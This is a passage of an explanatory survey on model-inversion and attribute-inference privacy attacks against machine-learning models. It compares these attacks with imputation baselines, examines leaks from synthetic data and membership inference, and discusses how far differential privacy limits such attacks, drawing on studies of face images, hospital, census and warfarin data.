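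They then rescored 27 attack set-ups with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model that can compare images. They gave it each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. PLG-MI, in the last two rows, is an attack that uses the target network's labels to train its generator.

| Attack and private photographs | Generator's training images | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini |
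|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | Flickr photographs | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | Flickr photographs | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | Portraits in art | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | Flickr photographs | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |

The third row is the strongest evidence against the standard test, because a generator of painted faces passes it for nearly three quarters of the targets. Some results collapsed, but the score of the label-only attack by Kahla and colleagues fell only from 80.9% to 72.9%.

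Gemini makes mistakes too. Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of those that people had accepted, but also 23% of those that people had rejected, so success rates based on its answers may also be too high. In another comparison with human judgment, the second classifier wrongly accepted 43.7% of the non-matching images and Gemini 15.1%. This supports the main criticism, although 43.7% is much lower than the 90% error rate that the same kind of classifier gets in the PPA test when Gemini's answers count as the truth.

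Smith and colleagues think standard tests usually understate the leak, partly because their own attack is stronger and partly because of the choice of classifier. They scored the same reconstructions with an ordinary classifier and with one trained to withstand deliberately misleading images, which should rely more on visible features. For one target network, the success rate was 43.0% with the ordinary classifier and 90.1% with the other. Smith and colleagues don't treat either figure as the true rate. Both classifiers were trained on the private photographs, so Ho and colleagues' objection could apply to the higher figure as well.

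A weak attack can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues made an undefended network's confidence scores more extreme without changing its predictions, and PPA's success fell from 90% to 56%. The network contained the same information about the faces as before, but the search now reached high confidence while still far from the target.

Whether fooling another network counts as success also depends on the harm. *DiffMI* (2025) defends testing on other face-recognition models because a real attacker may want an image that impersonates someone across several systems. According to *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), the DiffMI attack starts from an embedding, the list of numbers that a recognition system computes from a face, rather than from a class label. But the argument applies to both kinds of attack. An image that unlocks someone's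 account is dangerous even if no human would recognize the person in it. If the harm is that a stranger learns what someone looks like, human judgment is the better test, but there is still little evidence from it.

### When the class is not a person

A reconstructed face reveals a particular person only because all the photographs in its class show that person. A class such as "has diabetes" contains many people, and its typical member doesn't correspond to any one of them. The attacker might learn that people in the class tend to be heavier or have high blood sugar, which is already common medical knowledge.

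Researchers have run the same attacks on chest X-rays, where the classes are conditions such as pneumonia. Zhang and colleagues' generator attack succeeded 71% of the time. The pixel search succeeded 14% of the time, which is no better than guessing among the seven conditions. But an attack counted as successful if a second classifier recognized the right condition in the image, so the image shows what pneumonia looks like in general rather than any particular patient's chest.

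The result may not even be typical of the class, because the attacker searches for the input with the highest confidence. In the warfarin model, where each attribute adds a fixed amount, the search for a "low dose" patient would push every attribute to its limit and end with someone extremely old, extremely light and carrying A/A. This shows whether each attribute raises or lowers the dose, but not the genotype of the woman in the first example. To learn that, the attacker has to return to her own record. Classes with very few members, such as a rare diagnosis at a single hospital, are an exception, because a typical record could come close to describing a real patient.

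## Does the model reveal more than a guess made without it?

Survey researchers have worked on filling in missing answers since the 1970s, often by predicting them from the person's other answers. This is called imputation, and an attacker can use it to guess a hidden attribute without querying the target model. Publishing the model adds to the risk only if an attacker can learn more with it than by imputation.

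For the man on a high dose in the earlier example, someone who knows only how common the variant is among men like him would estimate a 10% chance that he carries it. Someone who also has other patients' doses and genotypes can calculate that 12.9% of high-dose men like him carry it. An attacker who queries the model also gets 12.9%, if its confidence scores are accurate. The attack improves on the 10% estimate but provides nothing new to someone who has the patient records. In a fair comparison, both sides therefore have the same background data and the same facts about the target, but only one has the model.

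An imputer picks the t that maximizes Pr[t | v], or Pr[t | v, y] if the imputer also knows the class label. Suppose the imputer knows Pr[t | v, y] exactly and the target's record was not in the training data. Then no attack on the model can do better on average, because the model can supply only facts about the population, which the imputer already has. So a model can help an attacker only by filling gaps in what the attacker knows about the population or by having memorized the target's own record.

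Researchers started with weaker baselines. According to Francis, two groups independently saw the need for a baseline in 2014, and both used the overall distribution of the hidden attribute, as the warfarin study did with its 36% baseline. The choice of baseline can determine the result. Francis reports that a well-known reconstruction attack on census statistics showed no vulnerability when compared with assigning people the majority race or ethnicity.

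### Accuracy on hospital and census records

To compare attacks with imputation, Jayaraman and Evans built two large datasets from public files. Texas-100X has 925,128 patient records from 441 hospitals, and the target model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 has 1,676,013 US census records from 2019, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year.

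For each dataset, they trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 50,000 records. The census network was right for 88% of its training records and 86% of new ones. The hospital network was right for 61% of its training records but only 46% of new ones.

The imputer was another neural network. It learned to predict the hidden attribute from the known ones, using separate records from the same population. This table shows how often each method guessed correctly:

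| Method | Census19: gender | Census19: race | Texas-100X: gender | Texas-100X: ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom attack | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| CAI | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Weighted CAI | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |
| CSMIA | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |

Imputation beat the Yeom attack in all four columns. It also beat CAI and CSMIA in three, but they were 4 percentage points ahead on gender in the census data. Jayaraman and Evans write that imputation outperformed all three attacks, despite this exception.

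Weighted CAI did best throughout, beating imputation by 1 to 5 points. It multiplies the model's confidence by the conditional prior, which is what the imputer estimates, so those points are all the attacker gained from having the model and the person's label.

### Did the imputer know the label?

All four attacks use the class label y. Imputation, as Jayaraman and Evans define it, uses only the known attributes v, which do not include y. In the census test, the attacker, unlike the imputer, therefore knew whether each person earned more than $90,000.

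If an attacker who has both the label and the model can't beat an imputer who has neither, the model is contributing very little. But if the attacker does beat the imputer, the label alone could be the reason. High earners are more often men, so weighted CAI's 5-point lead on gender could come entirely from knowing people's incomes. Training the imputer on the label as well would test this, but Jayaraman and Evans don't report doing so.

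### Ranking people instead of guessing for everyone

Jayaraman and Evans also compared how well the methods find people with one particular value, a goal they call sensitive value inference. The attacker flags every candidate whose score for that value is at least some threshold φ. The researchers mostly report PPV for the 100 highest scores, averaged over five runs.

The experiments used 10,000 candidates from each model's training data. In the hospital data the attacker looked for Hispanic patients, who made up about 28% of records, and in the census data for Asian respondents, who made up about 6%. Choosing people at random would give a PPV of about 28% for the hospital data and 6% for the census data. A perfect attack on the hospital data could list about 2,800 people before making a mistake.

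Imputation did better when the imputer had more background records. For Hispanic patients, its PPV was 62% with 5,000 records and 39% with 500. With 50 records it was 24%, slightly worse than picking at random.

Ranking by the model's confidence alone gave 28%, exactly the base rate. The method uses no background data, so changing that data didn't affect the result. This is weaker evidence against CAI than it seems, because this version uses only the score with "Hispanic" filled in, so it mostly ranks patients by how easily the network predicts their surgery. Ranking by the ratio of the two scores might have done better.

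Multiplying the confidence score and the imputation score together raised PPV from 24% to 35% with 50 background records, and from 39% to 47% with 500. With 5,000 records, the difference was within the margin of error (58% against 62%).

Jayaraman and Evans also trained a decision tree to find the best way to combine the imputer's confidence with the model's. With 5,000 records, the tree relied almost entirely on the imputer's confidence.

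### Reading the neurons

The results change when the attacker has white-box access and can see the activations inside the network, meaning how strongly each neuron responds to a record. Jayaraman and Evans designed an attack that looks for neurons whose activations track the hidden attribute:

1. Take background records for which the attacker knows each patient's ethnicity.
2. Change the ethnicity in all of them to "Hispanic" and run them through the network.
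3. For each neuron, calculate how strongly its activation correlates with the patients' real ethnicity.
4. Keep the ten neurons with the highest correlations.
5. Fill in "Hispanic" for each candidate, run the record through the network, and score it by a weighted average of the ten activations. Neurons with higher correlations get more weight.

Step 2 matters because the network takes ethnicity as an input. If the records kept their real values, some neurons would just reflect the recorded ethnicity, making them useless for a candidate whose ethnicity the attacker doesn't know. When everyone has the same value filled in, the activations can differ only because of the other attributes. In the hospital network, the neuron most correlated with Hispanic ethnicity had a correlation of 0.39. The researchers chose to use ten neurons after trying 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100.

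The table shows PPV among the 100 highest-ranked candidates. "× prior" means that the attacker multiplied the score by the imputer's estimate.

| Data and background records | Imputation | Confidence alone | Confidence × prior | Neurons alone | Neurons × prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas-100X, 5,000 | 62% | 28% | 58% | 49% | 59% |
| Texas-100X, 500 | 39% | 28% | 47% | 52% | 62% |
| Texas-100X, 50 | 24% | 28% | 35% | 47% | 42% |
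| Census19, 5,000 | 91% | 5% | 86% | 85% | 88% |
| Census19, 500 | 25% | 5% | 24% | 82% | 80% |
| Census19, 50 | 55% | 5% | 50% | 67% | 71% |

On both datasets, an imputer with 5,000 records did better than the neuron attack alone. With less background data, imputation got much worse, while the neuron attack on the hospital model stayed near 50%. With 500 hospital records, an attacker who combined the neurons with imputation reached 62%, the same as an imputer with 5,000 records, so in that test access to the network helped about as much as 4,500 extra patient records.

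The neuron attack probably has this lead because the network has already learned useful combinations of the patients' attributes from its 50,000 training records. The attacker then needs only a few labeled examples to find the combinations that correlate with ethnicity, whereas an imputer needs enough data to learn them from scratch. The class label can't explain the lead, because the neuron attack never uses it.

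However, the small-sample imputer looks like a weak baseline. On the census data its PPV was 55% with 50 records but only 25% with 500, and a good method should not get so much worse with ten times the data. A sample of 500 contains about 30 Asian respondents, very few for training a neural network. A simpler statistical method might have done better, so the 57-point gap at 500 records probably overstates what the target model revealed.

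The neuron attack also found people whom imputation would have missed. Jayaraman and Evans looked at candidates whose neuron score was above 0.90 but to whom an imputer with 5,000 records gave less than a 30% chance of being Hispanic. In the hospital data, there were about 76 such candidates per run, and 39 were Hispanic. In the census data, the equivalent group had about four people, three of them Asian. The researchers say that white-box attacks can "reliably identify" some such records, which is generous for the hospital data, where about half of the guesses were wrong.

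### When the background data come from the wrong place

An attacker's records may also come from a different population. To test this, the researchers trained the imputer and the neuron attack on patients from only some of the Texas hospitals.

| Source of background records | Hispanic share | Imputation with 5,000 / 500 / 50 records | Neurons alone with 5,000 / 500 / 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
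| All 441 hospitals | 28% | 62% / 39% / 24% | 49% / 52% / 47% |
| The 7 with the most patients | 30% | 63% / 39% / 40% | 49% / 50% / 45% |
| The 266 with the fewest patients | 19% | 44% / 41% / 37% | 49% / 49% / 52% |

Using records from the small hospitals made the imputer worse, even with 5,000 records, but left the neuron attack's performance roughly unchanged. Records from the seven largest hospitals worked as well as a sample from all of them. In the census data, 5,000 records from the most or least populous areas worked nearly as well as a representative sample (89% and 90%, compared with 91%). A skewed source is therefore a serious handicap only sometimes. In the 50-record column, the imputer did better with records from unrepresentative hospitals than with representative ones, which is another sign that it was erratic on small samples.

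The argument that these models are a privacy risk depends on the attacker having little data. Jayaraman argues in *Attribute Inference Attacks Pose Distribution Inference Risk to Models* that a model that reveals population statistics is a severe privacy risk when those statistics are private. If the statistics are public, an attacker can use them to impute the hidden attributes and has little use for the model.

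### Why Mehnaz and colleagues reached a different conclusion

Mehnaz and colleagues concluded that releasing their models of the Adult data "would add significant advantage to the adversary" who wants to know whether people are married. Jayaraman and Evans found almost no advantage from the same attack, CSMIA. The two groups agree on how well the attack works. Jayaraman and Evans wrote their own version and confirmed that it performed about as well as the original.

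Studies differ in what they compare the attack with. Mehnaz and colleagues used two baselines: always guessing the most common value and guessing at random. Neither queries the model or uses the person's other attributes or label. They deliberately left out imputation, arguing that an attacker often can't get a dataset from the same population.

Their measures, MCC and the G-mean, also favour any attack with some signal over always guessing the most common value, which scores 0 on both however accurate it is. The G-mean is the square root of recall times specificity, and specificity is the share of people without the sensitive value whom the attacker correctly does not flag.

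The next table adds a third baseline for the Adult decision tree, the income rule from earlier, which guesses "married" for high earners and "single" for everyone else:

| Method | Uses the model? | Accuracy | G-mean | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "single" | No | 52.1% | 0% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | No | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Guess from income | No | 70.1% | 64.7% | 0.441 |
| CSMIA | Yes | 70.3% | 65.0% | 0.443 |

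On all of these measures, CSMIA does far better than the first two baselines and practically the same as the income rule. Nearly all of the advantage that seemed to come from the model came from knowing people's incomes, which the attacker needed anyway to run the attack.

The income rule requires the attacker to know that high earners are more often married, which most people could guess without a dataset. For a less familiar pair, such as marital happiness and watching pornographic films, an attacker might not know which way the correlation runs and could learn it from the model. But CSMIA did only slightly better than chance on the marriage survey, so the attacker had little to learn.

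An attack can beat a baseline on one measure and lose to it on another. On the decision tree trained on the marriage survey, CSMIA's accuracy was 61%, well below the 80% from always guessing "no", but its MCC was higher (0.11 against 0). Mehnaz and colleagues count this as a success, though it would be a failure by the accuracy measure in Jayaraman and Evans's table.

### How good should the imputer's data be?

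Kabir and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the CSMIA paper, responded to the imputation critique. They distinguish ideal imputation, where the background data match the training data even within small groups, from practical imputation, where they don't. They argue that only practical imputation is realistic, so an attack that beats it shows that the model leaks information, even if ideal imputation beats the attack. Their imputer also learns from the class label, which removes the imputer's disadvantage in the earlier comparison.

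They used the Adult dataset to test how much the imputer's background data could differ from the training data, which was split almost evenly between married and single people. When one of the two groups made up only 10% or 20% of the imputer's records, imputation was less accurate than CSMIA and LOMIA, the label-only attack, no matter how many records the imputer had. Imputation was more accurate than the attacks only when the group's share was close to its share in the training data.

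In another test, the background data had the right overall correlation between income and marriage but the same correlation in every occupation, whereas the real correlations varied widely between occupations. Among the five occupations with above-average correlations, the two attacks beat practical imputation in the three most exposed.

The next table compares accuracy on everyone with accuracy when each attacker picks the groups that look easiest:

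| Data and people attacked | CSMIA | Ideal imputation | Practical imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, everyone | 62.6% | 65.4% | 63.0% |
| Hospital records, everyone | 61.0% | 59.3% | 51.6% |
| Adult, everyone | 70.0% | 74.5% | 65.1% |
| Census, 5% chosen by state | 73.3% | 66.9% | 64.3% |
| Adult, 10% chosen by occupation | 81.6% | 81.5% | 65.2% |
| Adult, 10% chosen by four attributes | 86.7% | 77.9% | 68.7% |

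When the attacks covered everyone, ideal imputation beat CSMIA on two of the three datasets. CSMIA did better when attackers chose which groups to target, but they chose different groups. The imputers picked groups where their method had worked on the background data, while the CSMIA attacker used the model's confidence scores. CSMIA's lead on these groups may therefore come from choosing better targets.

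The same caution applies to the study's most dramatic result, in which the attacker guessed the sex of a chosen 1% of hospital patients with 100% accuracy. The attacker chose these patients partly by their diagnosis on admission, and a group with a diagnosis such as a complication of pregnancy would be all women. Kabir and colleagues don't say who was in the group.

They are right that real attackers rarely have perfect data, and Jayaraman and Evans's results with 50 or 500 records support this. But their practical imputer is too easy to beat. An attacker could look up roughly how many adults are married and see that a background dataset split 90% to 10% needs correcting. On the Adult data, the practical imputer was also less accurate than the simple income rule (65.1% against 70.1%), which needs no background records. CSMIA was no better than that rule. A realistic baseline has to include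 whatever an ordinary person could guess from the label.

### The same test on other kinds of data

Comparing attacks with imputation has since become more common. *DeSIA* (2025), a study of attacks on published statistics, calls the problem "the imputation issue". It notes that recent work on attribute inference, often against image models, measures success with and without the target model.

*Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) studies models that fill gaps in data recorded over time. It uses a different control, a second model with the same design and settings as the target model but different training data. Both models can learn the general patterns, so if the target model is consistently better at inferring an attribute, it has probably memorized something about its training records. This control is stricter than imputation from a small sample, but it wouldn't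 detect a model that gives an attacker new knowledge about the population.

Other studies apply the test to synthetic data, artificial records that an organization publishes in place of real ones. Here the attacker predicts a real person's missing attributes from the published table instead of by querying a model. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, point out that this is the same task as imputation. For instance, MissForest, a standard imputation program, becomes essentially one of their attacks when trained on the published table. Any improvement in imputation therefore also improves the attack.

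They tested fourteen attacks on thirteen ways of producing such tables, using a score that gives more weight to rare values. If c out of n people have a value, each correct guess of it earns n/c points, and the score is the share of all possible points. In the group of 1,000 people where 200 have the sensitive value, a correct guess earns 5 points for each of those 200 and 1.25 points for each of the other 800. Guessing that nobody has the value earns 1,000 of the 2,000 points, or 50%. In general, always guessing the most common of C values scores 100/C percent, however common that value is.

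Golob and colleagues found that the method used to produce the synthetic data affected the risk far more than the type of attack. Most successful guesses came from population patterns that the data preserved, which agrees with what Jayaraman and Evans found for trained models. But some methods, including one based on a diffusion model, revealed more about the real people.

In *Neighborhood Watch*, Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026) found clearer leaks in three simple methods that build each artificial record from a few similar real ones. SMOTE picks a random point between a real record and one of its neighbors. Avatar takes a noisy weighted average of several neighbors. Simulant copies attributes from different neighbors and adds noise.

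The researchers split each dataset in half and made synthetic records from one half. They then trained two copies of the same simple predictor, which guesses a missing attribute from the five most similar records. One copy used the synthetic data, and the other used the real records in the untouched half. Both tried to fill in missing attributes for the people behind the synthetic data. The table shows the share of attributes for which the synthetic data gave better guesses:

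| Dataset | SMOTE | Avatar | Simulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| AIDS trial | 100% | 88% | 28% |
| California housing | 89% | 78% | 0% |

Synthetic records should normally be less useful for guessing people's hidden attributes than real records from the same population. When they are more useful, as they were for nearly every attribute with SMOTE, they must contain information about the particular people whose records were used to make them. The imputation test can therefore detect real leaks. However, the table doesn't show how large the leaks are, because it counts every attribute for which the synthetic data improved the guesses, even if only slightly.

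## Do the attacks expose people in the training data, or everyone like them?

A patient who lets researchers train a model on her record might worry that this puts her genotype at greater risk. To find out, researchers can attack people in the training data and other people from the same population, then compare the success rates. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* calls the difference the attribute advantage:

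attribute advantage = Pr[correct guess | record from the training data] − Pr[correct guess | record from the population]

An attacker can use the model to infer attributes of people whether or not they were in its training data. In the warfarin attack, accuracy differed by about 3 percentage points between the two groups. Attribute advantage measures this difference, so an attack that is correct for 90% of training patients and 90% of everyone else has an advantage of zero, no matter how much harm it does.

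The paper also considers comparing the attacker with someone who makes the best possible guess without the model, as the imputation tests do. It rejects this measure because a model would score worse just for learning a real pattern in the population. It attributes inferences from such a pattern to the pattern itself rather than to the model.

### Overfitting and influence

A model overfits when it makes smaller errors on its training records than on new ones. The paper works out the effect of overfitting for a simple case, where the model predicts a number and the hidden attribute has two equally common values. Switching between the values changes the prediction by τ, the attribute's influence. The model's errors follow a bell curve, with standard deviation σ_S on training records and σ_D on new ones.

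The attacker picks the value whose prediction is closer to the true outcome, and is wrong only if the model's error carries the outcome past the midpoint between the two predictions. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the attacker is right with probability Φ(τ/2σ), so

attribute advantage = Φ(τ/2σ_S) − Φ(τ/2σ_D)

Here is the result for an invented dosing model with a standard error of 5 mg on training patients and 10 mg on others:

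| Effect of the genotype on the predicted dose | Correct for training patients | Correct for other patients | Attribute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 5 mg | 69% | 60% | 9 points |
| 15 mg | 93% | 77% | 16 points |
| 50 mg | 100% | 99% | 1 point |

In the last row the model exposes nearly everyone's genotype, and the attribute advantage is close to zero. If the model didn't overfit, the two error sizes would be equal and the advantage would be zero in every row.

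Real data partly confirmed the theory. The researchers varied the maximum depth of decision trees trained on the warfarin records, and the attribute advantage rose as the trees overfitted more.

### Turning one attack into the other

An attacker can use attribute inference as a membership test. The attacker takes a complete record, hides one attribute, runs the attack, and answers "in the training data" if the attack recovers the right value. The advantage of this test (the share of training records it accepts minus the share of other records it accepts) equals the attack's attribute advantage. So if no membership test has an advantage against a model, no attribute inference attack has an attribute advantage against it either.

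The conversion also works in reverse, but less well. The attacker picks one of the m possible values at random, fills it in, and guesses that value only if a membership test classifies the completed record as training data. The attacker's advantage in inferring the attribute is then 1/m of the membership test's advantage.

This second conversion reveals a weakness in the measure. Suppose the hidden attribute has two values, and the membership test accepts every training patient's record, even with the wrong value filled in, and rejects everyone else's. The attacker is right about half of the training patients by chance, and never right about anyone else, because the attacker makes no guess for them. The attribute advantage is 50 points, even though the attacker has learned nothing about anyone's attribute. The paper acknowledges that attackers can inflate the measure by doing badly on people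 outside the training data, but argues that they can do so only if they can tell who is in the training data. That is also a loss of privacy, but it is different from learning someone's attribute, which the measure is named after.

A model can reveal who was in its training data even without overfitting. The paper describes a malicious training program that uses secret keys to add an artificial, coded record for each real one. An attacker with the keys can later query the model with the coded records. On three sets of images, such attackers achieved a membership advantage of at least 0.98 against large enough networks, while the networks' accuracy on new images fell by only 1 to 5 points on average. A small gap between training and test accuracy therefore does not protect against a malicious software supplier.

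### Why near-identical records are hard to tell apart

Many models are vulnerable to membership inference but show almost no attribute advantage. In *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) explain that this happens because the records an attribute attacker has to compare are similar.

An attribute attacker has to distinguish several versions of one person's record that differ only in the hidden attribute, whereas an ordinary membership test has to distinguish a training record from a stranger's, which usually differs in many ways. If the model gives nearly the same output for every version, a test that accepts the true one will also accept the false ones. Zhao and colleagues call the ability to tell a training record from its near neighbors "strong membership inference" and argue that attribute inference is impossible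 without it.

They tested this on location check-ins with 467 yes-or-no features, shopping records with 599, and images reduced to 50 numbers each. They altered training records by different amounts and ran five membership attacks on them. For one attack on the location data, the AUC was close to 0.5, or chance, when the altered record differed from the original in one to three features, and reached 0.7 when it differed in ten. Training the attacks on near neighbors as well did not solve the problem.

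For attribute inference, they hid the 15 most informative features of each location or shopping record, and the five most informative numbers of each image. The attacker tried every combination, 32,768 of them for 15 yes-or-no features, and chose the one that looked most like a training record. The table gives the highest attribute advantage among three attacks, in percentage points:

| Data | Classes the model predicts | All hidden features exactly right | Approximately right |
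|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 30 | 0.08 | 16.1 |
| Shopping | 2 | 0.001 | 3.7 |
| Shopping | 20 | 0.67 | 5.4 |
| Shopping | 100 | 0.51 | 13.1 |
| Images | 100 | 0.08 | 4.5 |

Getting 15 features exactly right is very hard, so the tiny numbers in the third column are unsurprising. But Zhao and colleagues report only slightly better results when they hid a single feature.

"Approximately right" is an easy standard. A guess qualifies if it is no further from the truth than a random guess is on average. For 15 yes-or-no features, this means getting at least eight right, which someone tossing coins would do half the time. With an advantage of 16 points, the attacker gets a rough picture of people in the training data more often than of others, but can't necessarily be confident about any particular feature.

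Overfitting increased only the approximate advantage. When the researchers enlarged the shopping dataset from 20,000 to 200,000 records, the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 37 points to 19, and the approximate advantage fell from 11.8 points to 2.6. The exact advantage stayed at about half a point or less.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that attribute inference worked better on the warfarin data because the warfarin model predicted a number, while theirs predicted classes. An attacker who knows that the true dose is 19 mg can measure how far off the prediction is for each candidate value, while a label such as "low" gives much less information. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Netflix model also predicted a number and the attacks on it had little success. The number of features may matter as much. The warfarin records in that study had only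 eight attributes, two of them genes that affect the dose, while the Netflix records had thousands.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a proof that attribute inference requires strong membership inference, but it has a gap. They assume that a record and its near neighbors look equally typical of the population, so an attacker can't tell them apart without the model. They then apply this assumption to attackers who do query the model. The attacker who guesses only when a membership test accepts the record is a counterexample, because it has a high attribute advantage but can't tell near neighbors apart. The argument is more convincing for attackers who try to guess correctly for everyone, as those in the experiments did.

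In this debate, "infeasible" has a narrow meaning. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the population's patterns, and they exclude attacks that exploit them. An attack could therefore correctly infer the marital status of 70% of people without contradicting their result, as long as it worked equally well on people outside the training data.

### Removing people from the training data

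A more direct way to test whether someone's own record exposes them is to delete it and train the model again. Jayaraman and Evans did this with the most vulnerable people, those whom their neuron attack had correctly identified but imputation would have missed. The table gives averages over five runs:

| | Hospital patients | Census respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people removed | 38.6 | 3.0 |
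| Still vulnerable after retraining | 23.4 | 2.2 |
| Newly vulnerable after retraining | 10.8 | 0.4 |

About 60% of the hospital patients were just as exposed by a model trained without their records. The attack's overall success hardly changed. With 500 background records, for example, its PPV among the 100 highest-ranked patients was 52% before those patients' records were removed from the training data and 54% after.

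The other 15 or so patients did drop out of the vulnerable group, which could mean that the first network had memorized something about them. But retraining a network changes its neurons even when the data stay the same, and people selected for extreme scores tend to get less extreme ones the second time. The 11 newly vulnerable patients suggest that chance plays a large part. Retraining on the full dataset would show how many patients drop out anyway, but Jayaraman and Evans don't report doing this.

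### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training, usually by adding random noise. A training method A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one person's record, and any set Y of possible models,

Pr[A(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ Y]

A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, replacing one record can make any outcome at most 1.1 times as likely. The factor is 2.7 for ε = 1, 148 for ε = 5, and almost 500 million for ε = 20. Many methods for neural networks use a slightly weaker version, which adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side.

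The guarantee limits how much the results can differ between training with a person's record and training without it, so it also limits the attribute advantage. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* proves that the membership advantage is at most e^ε − 1, and the attribute advantage can't be larger than the best membership advantage. This limit is about 10 points for ε = 0.1, but it is above 100 points for ε = 1 and so rules nothing out. The definition also implies a tighter limit, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 5 points for ε = 0.1 and 46 points for ε = 1.

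The definition of differential privacy doesn't limit how often an attacker is right about people in general. If thousands of other patients' records show that people on a low dose of warfarin usually carry the A/A genotype, a differentially private model can still reveal this, and an attacker can apply it to any patient whose dose they know.

### When the noise stopped the attack

In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues tested differential privacy on the warfarin data, with ε set to 0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100. For each value, they trained 100 private regression models by adding noise to the function that the regression minimizes.

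With ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only 5 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common genotype, compared with up to 22 points on the ordinary model. It was no more accurate on training patients than on others. With ε = 5, it was again more accurate on training patients, and as ε approached 20, it worked nearly as well as on the ordinary model.

Dosing patients with the private models was risky in a simulated clinical trial. The patients took warfarin for 90 days. Some started on a fixed dose of 10 mg a day, and others on a dose chosen by the ordinary or the private model. In every group, simulated doctors then adjusted the dose according to blood tests. The researchers used the simulated clotting levels to estimate each patient's risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

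Patients dosed by a private model with ε of 5 or less faced up to 1.26 times the risk of a bad outcome compared with patients on the fixed starting dose. The fixed dose requires no genetic data and reveals none, so a hospital would have done better using it than using a model private enough to stop the attack. Some evidence suggested that private models with ε of 20 or more improved on the fixed dose, but those models did little to protect the genotypes.

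### When the noise made no difference

Jayaraman and Evans trained their hospital and census networks with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, then repeated the neuron attack. The table shows PPV among the 100 highest-ranked candidates:

| Data and background records | Ordinary network | Private network |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 5,000 | 49% | 49% |
| Hospital, 500 | 52% | 48% |
| Hospital, 50 | 47% | 46% |
| Census, 5,000 | 85% | 88% |
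| Census, 500 | 82% | 85% |
| Census, 50 | 67% | 76% |

The changes in the hospital data are within the margin of error. In the census data, the attack did slightly better on the private network. Jayaraman and Evans suggest that the noise accidentally strengthened the link between some neurons and race. The average correlation between being Asian and the ten most useful neurons rose from 0.29 to 0.38.

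The attack worked about as well on people outside the training data as on those in it. With 5,000 background records, its PPV against networks trained with differential privacy was 49% for training patients and 48% for other patients. For census respondents, the figures were 88% and 89%. The attribute advantage was therefore close to zero under differential privacy, but the attack still found many of the people with the targeted attribute.

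### Why the two studies differ

One possible explanation is that noise stops an attack only when it also makes the model much less accurate. The private warfarin models made large errors when ε was low, so they had probably lost much of the relationship between genotype and dose that the attack exploited. The private census network was right for 86% of new records, the same as the ordinary one, and the attack on it still worked.

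The hospital network fits this explanation less well. Its accuracy on new records fell from 46% to 30%, but the attack was about as successful as before. Perhaps 30% accuracy is still enough for the attack to work. The network had to choose among 100 surgical procedures, so even the private version must have learned a lot about which patients have which operations.

Dataset size probably matters too. The noise has to hide the effect of one record, and that effect is smaller in a larger dataset. The warfarin models were trained on 2,644 patients and the networks on 50,000 records each, so the same ε should have distorted population patterns less in the networks.

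Another difference is that the warfarin attack used the model's predictions, while Jayaraman and Evans looked at neurons inside the network. Noise might protect a model's outputs better than its internal activations, but Jayaraman and Evans didn't test any output-based attack on the private networks, so their results don't show whether it does. The distinction also matters little for the warfarin model, because a linear regression has no hidden neurons and an attacker can work out all its coefficients by querying it.

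Part of the attack's success might not come from the training data. Each neuron combines attributes that the attacker already knows, and among several hundred neurons, some combinations might correlate with ethnicity by chance, even in an untrained network. If so, neither removing records nor adding noise would stop the attack. Running the attack on an untrained network would test this.

The warfarin study provides the clearest evidence that ε alone does not determine what an attacker can infer. Fredrikson and colleagues used a second private method, which publishes an artificial dataset based on noisy counts of patients with each combination of attributes. At every ε they tried, an attacker could infer VKORC1 more accurately from this dataset than from the private regression model, with accuracy as high as 63%. Both methods met the same formal guarantee, but the artificial dataset preserved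 more of the relationship between genotype and the other attributes. The attack on this dataset was also more accurate for training patients than for others at every ε, a difference that the guarantee limits but does not rule out.

### Is it a breach of privacy or just science?

Francis and Wagner dismissed most of the warfarin attack's success as legitimate statistical inference. Jayaraman and Evans trace this kind of argument to a 2016 blog post by Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a university reading list, describes the post as a response to inference attacks on machine learning.

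Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues made the argument in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), during a dispute over the US Census Bureau's plan to protect the 2020 census results with differential privacy. Critics had used names and locations to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million voters in North Carolina, and found that their predictions were as accurate with the protected data as with the older data. They took this as a sign that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues replied that the method had worked as intended, because it is supposed to preserve statistical patterns while hiding individual responses.

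Their main example is a 40-year-old smoker, Mr. S. The argument goes as follows:

1. Medical studies have established that smoking causes cancer.
2. Someone who learns that Mr. S smokes can therefore conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer.
3. The studies did not depend on his data. Researchers made the discovery before he was born.
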